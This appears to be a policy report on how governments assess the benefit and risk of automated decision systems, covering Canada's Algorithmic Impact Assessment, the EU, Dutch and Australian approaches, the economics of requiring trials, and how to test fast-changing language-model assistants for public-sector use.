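Suppose a system gets 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, it deducts 15% of the risk points. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, so the system falls to level II. The software may now decide cases without a person, and the department's most senior official no longer has to approve it. Any system with between 87 and 99 risk points can drop a level like this. To stay in level IV after the deduction, a system needs more than 150 of the 169 points, so few systems will need approval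 from ministers if their departments report good safeguards.

Giving departments credit for safeguards is reasonable, but the 80% rule adds up points from very different topics. A department could earn nothing for consultation and still get the full deduction if it scored well enough on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. The secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it also means that not knowing the answer to a risk question can lower a system's risk score. If six of the 90 points in the example came from questions the department could not answer, the system would score 84 points, or just under 50%, and fall in level II without any deduction for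 mitigation. As a partial protection, a few questions, such as whether the training data represent the people the system will serve, let departments answer "unsure" and require them to explain why. Outside reviewers should also notice gaps, but they only review systems at level II or above.

A higher score means a higher estimated risk of harm, but no score shows that a system is useful. A level I system could waste money for years without breaking any of the rules for its level.

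### What departments have to say about benefit

The questions about benefit come near the start of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, under "reasons for automation". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives their wording. A department selects its motives from a list that includes reducing a backlog, improving decisions and using "innovative approaches". It also describes its clients' needs and assesses how well the system is likely to meet them. The available ratings are slightly, moderately and very effective, with no option for a system that may not work.

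The department then gives its performance targets, its current performance against them and the change it expects from the system. It must also say whether it considered a non-automated alternative.

These questions cover about half of a benefit test. The department reports current performance, which is a comparator, and the change it expects, which is a prediction that someone could check. But the department does not have to check it. Some other questions are reworded between the two rounds. At the design stage, for example, the department says whether it *will* assess how well the system performs for people of different ages, races and genders, and before launch it says whether it *has* done so. The questions on overall performance are not reworded, so a department about to launch a system still reports only what it expects.

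The housing office from the earlier example could answer all of these questions honestly without revealing that the tool is barely better than random checks. It would tick "very effective" based on the vendor's figures.

### What changed in June 2025

Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. The questionnaire is also 21 questions longer than an earlier version, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions according to the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. Systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

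The most useful change for judging benefit is testing for accuracy. The 2023 directive made departments set up tests for bias but did not mention accuracy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes testing for both before launch as a requirement at every level. An accuracy test should expose the weakness of the housing office's tool. But the 2024 draft set no pass mark, so under that wording the office could record the poor result and launch anyway.

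The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed asking departments whether a system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. By spring 2025 that question was no longer in the impact section. The secretariat also proposed a rule, in a separate policy, that automated decision systems must have "clear benefits" for clients and Canadian society. The government's summary of the June 2025 changes does not mention this rule. Neither proposal specified what would count as evidence, and departments would probably have answered the question about effectiveness with the same forecasts they give now.

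Departments must publish information on how effectively and efficiently a system meets its programme's objectives. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring evidence of outcomes, but the information comes after launch. The 2023 text does not require departments to compare the system with the old process, or set a minimum level of performance below which they must stop using it.

### Peer review

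Outside experts have to review any system at impact level II or above before launch, and the department has to publish their report or a plain-language summary. This is the strongest check in the Canadian process. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers confirm the impact level and look at the data, the model, the evidence of testing and the plans for managing risk. If they report "major issues", the department often has to make substantial changes before launch.

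The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* first has reviewers check whether the department answered the questions accurately and whether its documents support the answers. Reviewers do not have to rerun the system to see whether they get the same outputs. A reviewer can therefore confirm that a department expects to clear its backlog, and has a document explaining why, even if no one has measured the backlog after a trial.

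Reviewers also cannot block a system. The department chooses them and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. Their report goes to the senior official in charge of the programme "for consideration", and the department can reject their recommendations if it explains why. Only level IV systems need approval from outside the department.

### What the public record shows

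Departments were slow to publish assessments. An early article in Research Money, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited a newspaper report that only one had been published, from the Treasury Board itself. There were 18 by April 2024, according to Western News (2024). *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, reports 22 by August, nearly half of them concerning the immigration department.

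In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, which lists 409 of them at 42 departments and agencies. Comparing that number with the 22 assessments does not give a compliance rate, because the two counts are more than a year apart and the register includes early projects and tools that play no part in decisions about clients. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that departments use 86% of the registered systems internally. But some internal systems still need an assessment, such as a tool that helps officers sort visa applications. Someone would have to go through the register and work out which systems fall under the directive.

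The published assessments also cannot show how often the process stops a bad idea. Departments publish the version they complete just before launch, so a project dropped after the first round would have no published assessment. The process may have prevented some failures without the public knowing.

### The European Union's rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before an organisation first uses certain high-risk AI systems. It applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for uses such as welfare eligibility, asylum claims and some kinds of policing. Banks that score people's creditworthiness and insurers that price life or health cover must also do one. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt.

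The assessment has to describe

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The list does not include expected benefit, so a welfare office could complete all six parts for a tool that finds no more errors than random selection would. An organisation must notify a national supervisory authority of the results but can go ahead without the authority's approval.

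The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but on 29 June the Council of the EU adopted amendments to the Act that moved the date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). European governments therefore have no record of compliance with Article 27 yet.

### The Dutch and Australian versions

The Netherlands has an older assessment that comes closer to testing benefit. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Impact Assessment Fundamental Rights and Algorithms for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, after the childcare benefits scandal. Officials first discuss why they want an algorithm, then its data and design, and then how they will use the output. In the last part, they work through the legal test for interfering with a fundamental right, asking whether the algorithm effectively achieves its aim, whether something less intrusive would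 do, and whether the aim justifies the interference.

Under the legal test, whether an intrusion on rights is justified depends partly on its benefit. If a fraud model intrudes on the privacy of 100,000 families and catches no more fraud than random checks, the intrusion is very hard to justify. Asking about less intrusive options also gives officials something to compare the algorithm with, which Article 27 does not explicitly require. But the officials answer these questions in a discussion, and they can call an algorithm effective just because they believe it will be.

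Utrecht researchers later piloted the assessment on 15 algorithms at Dutch government organisations. It got lawyers, data specialists and managers to discuss an algorithm together, which is useful in itself. But the pilot tested the questionnaire, not whether using it leads to better services. To find that out, researchers would have to compare algorithms that went through the assessment with similar ones that did not. The Court of Audit's 2024 survey also suggests that use has been patchy across government.

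Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has an impact assessment tool for federal agencies, which grew out of a pilot in 2024. An agency first defines its problem, the non-AI alternatives and the benefits it expects. The guidance encourages it to choose measures of success that it can check once the system is running. The agency then rates the risks, and if all of them are low it can skip most of the remaining questions. Naming the measures in advance improves on Canada's three degrees of effectiveness because it is harder for the agency to pick a flattering measure later. But the agency can still launch the system before taking any of those measurements.

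### Do assessments make systems better?

Supporters of AIAs argue that the assessments work mainly by changing what officials consider early on. An official who has to name the people a system could harm may redesign it before changes become expensive. The World Privacy Forum says that assessments also improve when people from different professions write them together. The US research institute Data & Society worked with San José, California, on a process that would let community groups respond to a pilot of cameras mounted on vehicles. The cameras detected potholes, but also tents and lived-in cars. The Data & Society article *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* explains that the groups were meant to influence the scope of the pilot, which a test of the cameras' accuracy would not have let them do.

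There is little direct evidence for this effect. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which 38 university students used Canada's questionnaire or one of two others to assess imaginary generative AI systems. The study found early signs that the exercise changed how students saw the risks. This gives the argument some support, but the students had no deadline, budget or political pressure to launch.

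The case that assessments improve accountability is stronger. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads Canada's published assessments to understand how software affects decisions about his clients, such as whether they may work or have to live apart from their spouses. Without the assessments, he might not know that an algorithm was involved. They are valuable even if the algorithm is useless, because they help him challenge it.

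Critics reply that an assessment records what a department intends but little about what happens. The communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey made an early version of this argument in Research Money, suggesting that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate systems and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. Das and colleagues make a similar criticism of Canada's AI register, which the government compiled partly from the assessments. They found that it describes the technology and the hoped-for efficiency but mostly leaves out the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that officials need to use the systems. They warn that accountability could become "a performative compliance exercise". Their study examines the register's wording, so it cannot show whether the systems work, which would also be hard to learn from the register itself.

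Algorithmic impact assessments were not designed to test for benefit, so it is a little unfair to blame them for not doing so. Even people who want stronger assessments tend to concentrate on harm. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) sets out ten components for judging an assessment process. They include public consultation, the choice of assessors and redress for harm, but none of them is measured benefit. The main danger is that a minister or a journalist will see a completed assessment and assume that someone has checked whether the system works.

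### Adding a benefit test

Canada could add a benefit test to its existing assessment, because departments already report current performance and the change they expect. Before launch, a department would also have to report the results of a trial and what it compared the system with. The comparison should include the best simple alternative, if there is one. The department should set a pass mark at the design stage, before it sees any results.

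The housing office's best alternative is the one-line rule about rent increases, which finds 1,300 errors in 5,000 reviews, or 26%. Suppose the tool finds 30%, as the vendor promises. By the earlier formula for trial size, the office then needs about 1,970 reviews from each list to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its staff already do 5,000 reviews a year, so they could finish in under ten months by taking claims from both lists, and they would still be correcting errors during the trial. They would also need to record what happened to the tenants.

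The directive would have to accommodate a trial like this. In the secretariat's 2024 draft, a system is "in production" as soon as it affects real clients, even during user testing. A department therefore has to complete its assessment and any peer review before it can collect outcome evidence, and it doesn't have to seek approval again once it has that evidence. The directive could require one approval for a trial on a limited number of people and another for general use. Departments already have to review and update their assessments on a schedule, so the second approval could be part of an update.

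Somebody would also need the power to refuse that second approval. Peer reviewers are the obvious people to check the results, but they would need the trial data and probably more time than they get now. If the official who runs the programme could still overrule them, a poor result might change nothing, as when Dane County kept its bail score. At least for level III and IV systems, someone who does not depend on the savings should make the final decision.

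A system should have to pass separate tests for benefit and risk, and the benefit result should not count toward the risk score. If a department could subtract points for hours saved, a very efficient system might drop from level III to level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision.

A full trial would be excessive for many level I systems, where comparing a few months of ordinary records might be enough. The workload for the others looks manageable, since Canadian departments published only about five assessments a year up to August 2024. The number may well have risen since the June 2026 deadline for older systems, but even at several times the earlier rate, a small central team could check the results of every trial.

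## How much evidence is enough, given the cost of delay?

Requiring more evidence keeps out harmful systems but delays good ones. How much to require therefore depends on how much the agency stands to gain or lose, how long a study takes, and how likely the system is to work. Health economists have developed methods for this kind of decision, and a simple version needs only basic arithmetic.

### A five-year example

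Suppose a pensions agency can buy a tool that will last five years. With probability p, the tool will work and be worth £10 million a year more than current practice, after costs. Otherwise, it will leave the agency and its clients £8 million a year worse off. A one-year trial would cost £1 million and show conclusively whether the tool works, but the agency could not use the tool until the trial ended.

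In millions of pounds, adopting the tool now is worth

5 × [10p − 8(1 − p)] = 90p − 40.

If the agency runs the trial first, it pays £1 million either way and gets four years of use if the tool works:

4 × 10p − 1 = 40p − 1.

Adopting the tool now and running the trial first have the same expected value when p is 0.78. The trial is the better choice when p is between 0.025 and 0.78, and below 0.025 it is not worth its cost. An agency that never considered a trial would adopt the tool whenever p was above 0.44. At p = 0.6, it would expect to gain £14 million, compared with £23 million if it ran the trial first.

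A probability of 78% is high for an unproven product. Even among German health apps that had passed a preliminary check and finished their trials, only 68% proved a benefit.

The example assumes that the agency cannot drop the tool after adopting it, that the tool becomes worthless on a fixed date, and that a pound in five years is worth as much as a pound today. It also assumes a quick trial. If the trial took two years, running it first would be worth 30p − 1, and the break-even probability would fall to 65%. The break-even probability would be 49% with a four-year trial, which is roughly what Wisconsin would have needed to measure graduation rates. An agency facing a slow trial can therefore justify adopting on weaker evidence, but it should first look for an earlier outcome that predicts the final one.

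### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing. If the pensions agency could find out today, for free, whether the tool works, it would adopt the tool only if it did, for an average gain of p × £50 million. At p = 0.6 that is £30 million, compared with £14 million for adopting the tool without testing it, so perfect information is worth £16 million. The trial adds only £9 million because it costs money and delays the answer by a year.

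Real trials also sometimes give wrong results. If a trial passes 80% of tools that work and 5% of tools that do not, running it first is worth about £17.6 million at p = 0.6, which is still more than adopting now. The break-even probability falls from 78% to 66%.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies this method to AI. The value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what a pilot is worth, so an organisation should also estimate how much it can learn from the specific pilot. By this measure, a silent trial has no value as evidence of benefit, although it may be worth running to learn about risk.

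A pilot's size also limits what it can show. In one of Srivastava's invented cases, 1% of the refunds a system issues are unsafe, and each unsafe refund costs $200. The organisation will accept losses of up to $300,000 a year, and its staff can review 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. A pilot with 300 refunds a day would stay within the limit even with no reviewers. At 1,644 refunds a day, the staff would have to catch 75% of all unsafe refunds to stay within the limit, but would catch only 31%.

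### Four choices instead of two

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies*, set out four options for a health system: approve a product, approve it while research continues, allow it only in research, or reject it. They first ask whether the product is likely to be worth its cost and whether approving it would commit money that the health system could never recover. They then ask whether more research seems worthwhile, whether it is possible once the product is in general use, and whether other uncertainties, such as future prices, will resolve by themselves. Finally, they ask whether the research is worth its cost and whether the benefits of early approval exceed what it gives up.

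The pensions agency faces all four options if it can study the tool while using it and withdraw it after a year. In that case, adopting with research is worth

[10p − 8(1 − p)] + 40p − 1 = 58p − 9.

If withdrawing a failed tool costs £6 million, perhaps to rehire staff and restore old records, this falls by 6(1 − p). The table shows which option has the highest expected value at each probability that the tool works. It assumes that without a study nobody would find out whether the tool worked.

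| Best choice | Withdrawal is free | Withdrawal costs £6 million | Withdrawal is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Below 2.5% | Below 2.5% | Below 2.5% |
| Use only in research | 2.5–44% | 2.5–58% | 2.5–78% |
| Adopt with research | 44–97% | 58–96% | Never |
| Adopt without research | Above 97% | Above 96% | Above 78% |

A tool with an even chance of working is worth adopting while research continues if withdrawal is free, but should be used only in a trial if withdrawal costs £6 million, even though the tool and the evidence are the same. Claxton and colleagues reach the same conclusion for medicine, where a product can look like good value and still belong only in research because approval would commit the health system to costs it could not recover. Their example is equipment whose price accountants spread over many years of future patients. If the health system withdraws approval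 early, it has still paid the share assigned to patients who will never use the equipment.

Adopting a system while studying it also requires that the study remain possible, which became difficult with England's stroke software. If widespread use rules out a good study, early approval helps people who could benefit now but deprives future patients of the evidence. Keeping the old procedure in some offices reduces this conflict.

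Sometimes an agency can learn about a tool only by adopting it widely, as with a fraud tool that compares claims across every office. If the pensions agency could not run a trial first but could withdraw for free, adopting the tool while studying it would be worth more than rejecting it at any p above about 0.16. At p = 0.2, the agency would expect to lose £4.4 million in the first year and spend £1 million on the study, but gain £8 million in later years. Claxton and colleagues accept this reasoning only where the research is impossible without approval and worth more than the expected losses.

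A lower price makes approval more attractive, but Claxton and colleagues note that it can be right to reject even a free product, or allow it only in research, if its effects are uncertain enough or it might do harm. The same applies to the AI assistants that US agencies can get for $1.

According to *Assessment of medical device features in health technology assessment*, 86% of the NICE guidance documents that did not recommend routine adoption of a medical technology called for more studies. Products with some specific clinical evidence for their claims were 1.5 times as likely to be recommended as products with none. The number and design of the studies did not correlate with the decision. The sample of 68 evaluations may have been too small to detect a relationship, but NICE does not seem to have applied a fixed standard of proof.

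### Does waiting teach anything?

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty about AI's harms justifies slower adoption, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of those harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which some sectors may be unable to give up a new technology that proves harmful. In their model, society learns about the harms over time, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gradual adoption is then best, because each year without evidence of harm makes further adoption safer.

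In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harms appear only through use and are more likely to appear with wider use. If adoption is reversible, the best policy can be to adopt fully and immediately, even at an expected loss in the first period. Much of the case for caution returns if adoption is irreversible.

A single agency usually falls between these two models. It has to use a tool to learn its effects, but it can learn a lot from small-scale use, and wider use mainly helps to rule out rare harms. An agency could therefore reasonably try a tool on a tenth of its claims first and expand in stages.

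### A low bar attracts weak products

The threshold also affects which products vendors submit. If a useless product passes a trial with probability α, the trial costs the vendor C, and approval is worth R, a vendor that knows its product is useless will still expect to profit from applying whenever

α × R > C.

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator can deter such applicants by setting α at C/R, about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial. An earlier talk, *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (Tetenov, 2012), applied the argument to new government programmes as well as drugs.

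*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a $10 million trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it has no reason to run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Cutting the pass rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would make testing them unprofitable.

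They also estimate what a company could expect from testing a placebo under simplified versions of US drug rules, if testing costs $50 million and approval is worth $10 billion. The company would lose $44 million on average if both of two trials had to succeed, and gain $444 million if one success out of two was enough. As they acknowledge, companies seldom know that a drug is useless, and lawsuits, sceptical insurers and damage to their reputation also deter them from seeking approval for one. But companies have many abandoned drugs they could try if the odds of approval improved. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends this work to companies with different attitudes to risk, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends it to adaptive trials.

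A vendor might pay £200,000 for a trial to win a government AI contract worth £20 million in profit. To deter vendors from submitting products they know are useless, the trial would have to pass fewer than 1% of useless products, a stricter standard than the usual 5%. If the agency pays for the whole trial, vendors spend almost nothing and no reasonable standard deters them. Agencies may still want to pay, because good small vendors often cannot. They could ask each vendor for a deposit and return it if the product passes, which costs little to a vendor that is confident in its product. Limiting the size of the first contract would also help by reducing the profit a vendor could make from a useless product.

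### Stricter proof where mistakes cost more

Drug regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% risk of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used US data on the burden of each disease to calculate the level of risk that would minimise the combined expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, that level was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

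An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), adds that a trial should be larger when its result will affect more patients. By the same logic, a national benefits ministry should run a larger trial than a single council.

In a public service, the equivalent of disease severity is how badly people fare under the current system, relative to the harm a bad tool could do. Software that finds people missing out on benefits could reasonably require little evidence if a mistake means one wasted letter, but a tool that triggers fraud accusations should require much more.

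Bates and colleagues object that Isakov and colleagues ignore how companies would respond to a lower threshold. In the $1 billion example, if the regulator accepted a 25% chance that an ineffective drug would pass, five ineffective drugs would pass for every effective one, even if every effective drug passed. That means 83% of approved drugs would be ineffective. The objection is strong where approval brings large profits. A low threshold is safer when passing it leads only to a small first contract, or when the agency is testing a tool it built itself, although the agency's own developers may also want their project to succeed.

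### Objections to waiting

People who complain about delay usually assume that the system works. In the pensions example, a year's delay costs £10 million if the tool works but saves £8 million if it does not, so if the tool has a 60% chance of working, the expected cost of delay is £2.8 million. A randomised trial also need not delay access for everyone, since half the people in Sweden's mammography trial had AI-supported screening from the start. But when a tool is cheap, easy to withdraw and very likely to help, agencies should adopt it without waiting for more evidence.

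Waiting can also have benefits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. When AI is improving quickly, full deployment can become less attractive relative to waiting, because a system installed today may capture only part of the later improvement. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The model leaves out competition, which matters less for a housing office than for a company.

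A trial compares an AI tool with existing practice, so it tests both. This answers a second objection, that it is unfair to demand proof only from the new tool when governments rarely test what they already do. The objection would be a good one if the agency had to prove that the AI was good in some absolute sense, but in a trial even a mediocre tool should beat a terrible old method. The only advantage existing practice gets is that keeping it avoids the cost of switching, although that cost can be large.

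The objection that small agencies cannot run trials is largely correct. Suppose a council is a hundredth the size of the pensions agency, so that it would gain £100,000 a year from a tool that works and lose £80,000 a year from one that fails. A trial would still cost about £1 million, because the number of cases it needs depends on the size of the effect, not the size of the council. No council would pay for that alone, since even a tool certain to work would bring in only £400,000 over the four years left after the trial. If the tool had a 60% chance of working, each council would adopt it untested and expect to gain £140,000 over five years. If 100 similar councils shared the trial, each would pay £10,000 and expect to gain £230,000. Central government should therefore organise or fund such trials, and exempt small agencies from running their own when they can rely on a shared result.

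### Harm to a few people

As in policing, a large expected value can hide serious harm to a minority. A tool that gives 100,000 pensioners £120 each and costs 200 others £10,000 each has a net benefit of £10 million. Expected value therefore favours the tool, even though 200 people may lose their homes. More evidence of the average benefit would only strengthen the case for adoption.

Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge the same difficulty with drugs that help many patients slightly and severely harm a few. One solution is to set a limit on serious harm that applies however large the benefit. Srivastava does this by requiring a system to pass separate checks for risk and value before an organisation expands its use. If the limit in the pensions example were one serious loss per 500 people, then by the rule of three a trial would need about 1,500 people, none of whom suffered such a loss.

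A fixed limit will sometimes exclude a tool that would have done more good than harm. Elected officials should decide how much average benefit to give up to protect a few people, because that is a political choice, and they should do so openly and before they see the trial results.

### The case for presuming that predictive systems fail

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* for a presumption against predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Examples include bail scores and school dropout scores. Robodebt falls outside this definition because it applied a fixed rule to past income.

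The researchers reviewed 387 articles and reports, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences for closer study. They list seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome in the data may differ from what the agency cares about, as when a health system uses past spending to measure medical need.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system will judge.
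- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method.
- The system may work worse for some groups, in ways that technical fixes cannot cure.
- A proper right to challenge decisions uses up much of the time the system was meant to save.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

"Against Predictive Optimization" examined eight systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them, and found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw it looked for in all eight. It concludes that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that a developer who cannot answer these criticisms should not be allowed to proceed. The burden of proof should be heaviest where a government imposes a serious hardship, such as detention, on people who cannot go elsewhere.

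The evidence does not show how often predictive systems fail. The researchers chose consequential cases, and for many combinations of system and flaw they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. A flawed system can still be better than the officials or crude rules it replaces.

But they are right about the burden of proof, partly because an agency that wants the tool can set p at 80%, just above the break-even point in the pensions example, and skip the trial. If the tool does not work, adopting it untested loses £40 million, whereas a trial would have lost £1 million. Trialling a tool that works costs £11 million. Unless an independent reviewer has good reason to think success is very likely, a trial is the safer default for systems that are hard to withdraw.

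A short trial may also miss harms that take time to develop. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. Then families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass start to drive less carefully because they believe they are safe. A one-year trial would have ended before most of this happened. An agency that adopts a predictive system should therefore keep a comparison group for several years after a successful trial.

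Agencies that reject a predictive system still need another way to decide. Wang and colleagues suggest simple categories that people could understand and debate, such as the age groups US states used to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccines. Another option is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though this would not suit bail decisions. An agency can include either method in its trial of the predictive system and adopt the system only if it does better.

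## How can evidence rules cover general-purpose systems that change every few months?

The pensions agency in the earlier example was buying a tool with one job that would stay the same for five years. An assistant built on a large language model has no single intended use, because the same official can ask it to summarise a report and then draft a refusal letter. Its maker may also replace the model before a trial of it ends.

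*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on simple questions, shows how quickly models change. The Google researchers finished writing the questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in their main results, published that November, were newer than the questions. They had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests to a successor. Trials of German health apps, by comparison, took 20 months on average.

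### Approving a model, a product or a use

Approving the model itself requires the least testing, because one set of tests can serve every agency. But a model's output also depends on what an agency builds around it. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026), a review of models that interpret signals such as heart tracings, notes that a system's behaviour depends partly on its prompt templates and the databases it searches. It adds that the same system can diagnose disease, write reports or answer questions, and that each use carries different risks. Testing for model approval can therefore rule out insecure or very unreliable models, but it cannot show that using an approved model helps anyone.

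Approving a product, such as Microsoft's Copilot Chat, covers more of these details, but the product can change while its name stays the same. Copilot Chat could not search the web when inspectors reviewed it at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in the winter of 2025–26, but the department later reported that it could.

Approving each use separately gives the most relevant evidence, but it takes a lot of work. TAIRC recommends this approach in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, arguing that an agency should assess a model within a particular system, doing a defined public task under an enforceable contract. If 50 agencies each had 20 uses for an assistant and the model changed three times a year, reassessing every use after every change would take 3,000 assessments a year.

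Approving classes of similar uses is a reasonable compromise. If the same 1,000 uses fall into ten classes, a shared team could test each class after each change with 30 assessments a year, and agencies would add a short local check whenever they started a new use. The classes should depend on who relies on the output and what happens if nobody notices a mistake. Agencies could start with something like this:

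| Class of use | Example | Evidence before general use |
|---|---|---|
| Text about no particular person | Summary of a public report | Shared tests |
| Text about a person that an official can check at once | Letter confirming an appointment | Shared tests and a sample of local letters |
| Text that someone will later rely on for a decision | Clinical note, summary of an appeal | Local accuracy test and a staggered roll-out |
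| Recommendation, score or ranking | Advice on whether a claimant qualifies | Randomised trial that measures outcomes |

Agencies that classify their own uses of AI will be tempted to pick the class with the lightest rules, as US agencies have been with the high-impact label, so the shared team should check a sample of the classifications.

### What agencies can share

Agencies can share security and consistency tests, trials of how officials work with a drafting tool, and marking schemes. For a tool that summarises documents, TAIRC suggests separate counts of unsupported claims, missing rules, wrong citations and confusion between current and outdated law, because a single accuracy score would hide the worst errors. A central team could write that scheme once, and each agency could apply it to its own files.

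Each agency still has to find out how well the tool handles its own cases, how carefully its staff check the output and how good its existing practice is. A local check can be small. Suppose a shared test found errors in 4% of summaries, and an agency finds errors in 16 of 200 of its own. If the agency's true error rate were 4%, the chance of finding at least that many would be under 1%, so the agency should stop relying on the shared result.

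An agency's test results are only useful to other agencies if it records what it tested. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* proposes a standard evidence package that lists the model version, the prompt design, the databases searched and the arrangements for human oversight. A newer OMB memo, M-26-04, already requires US agencies buying language models to obtain some documents from vendors, including an acceptable-use policy and information about the model. These documents help identify a product but do not show that it works for the agency.

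Shared test questions also have to stay secret. Ho and colleagues warn that a model can score too well on a benchmark if its training data included the questions. The Google researchers have published only 112 of their 544 questions for this reason.

### Why a purchasing test should repeat its questions

*Humanity's First Exam* has 136 sets of four closely related questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers put each question to each model six times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly.

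The researchers then estimated how often a model would give 16 correct answers out of 16 if asked each of the four questions in a set four times. The same five models averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%. Small differences between models on a single try also became large on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

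If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

If a model always misreads forms with handwritten corrections, people who send in such forms will get the wrong result however often they reapply. If it answers inconsistently, two tenants with the same facts may get different answers. Using a second model as a check may not help much, because different models often failed the same question. In one set, 15 of the 18 models did so.

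An agency could copy this method with 100 of its own cases. It would write three variants of each, changing the names or the order of the facts, and run the original and each variant four times, for 1,600 runs in total. It should measure both the overall error rate and the share of cases with all 16 answers correct. It should also test the settings it will pay for, because a vendor could win a contract with an expensive setting and then deliver a cheaper one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the stricter measure 68% of the time when the researchers let it reason at length, but only 35% of the time at its lowest setting.

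The 86% figure does not show how often these models fail at office work. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. People working without tools answered one question from each set and got 91% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured how consistent the people were. An agency should therefore give its own officials the same test before deciding that a model is too unreliable.

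### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA lets the maker of a medical device get future changes approved along with the device by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The maker can then make those changes without a new application.

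The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging. Its plan allows the maker to speed it up as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use. But the maker has to apply again to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, which the plan does not mention.

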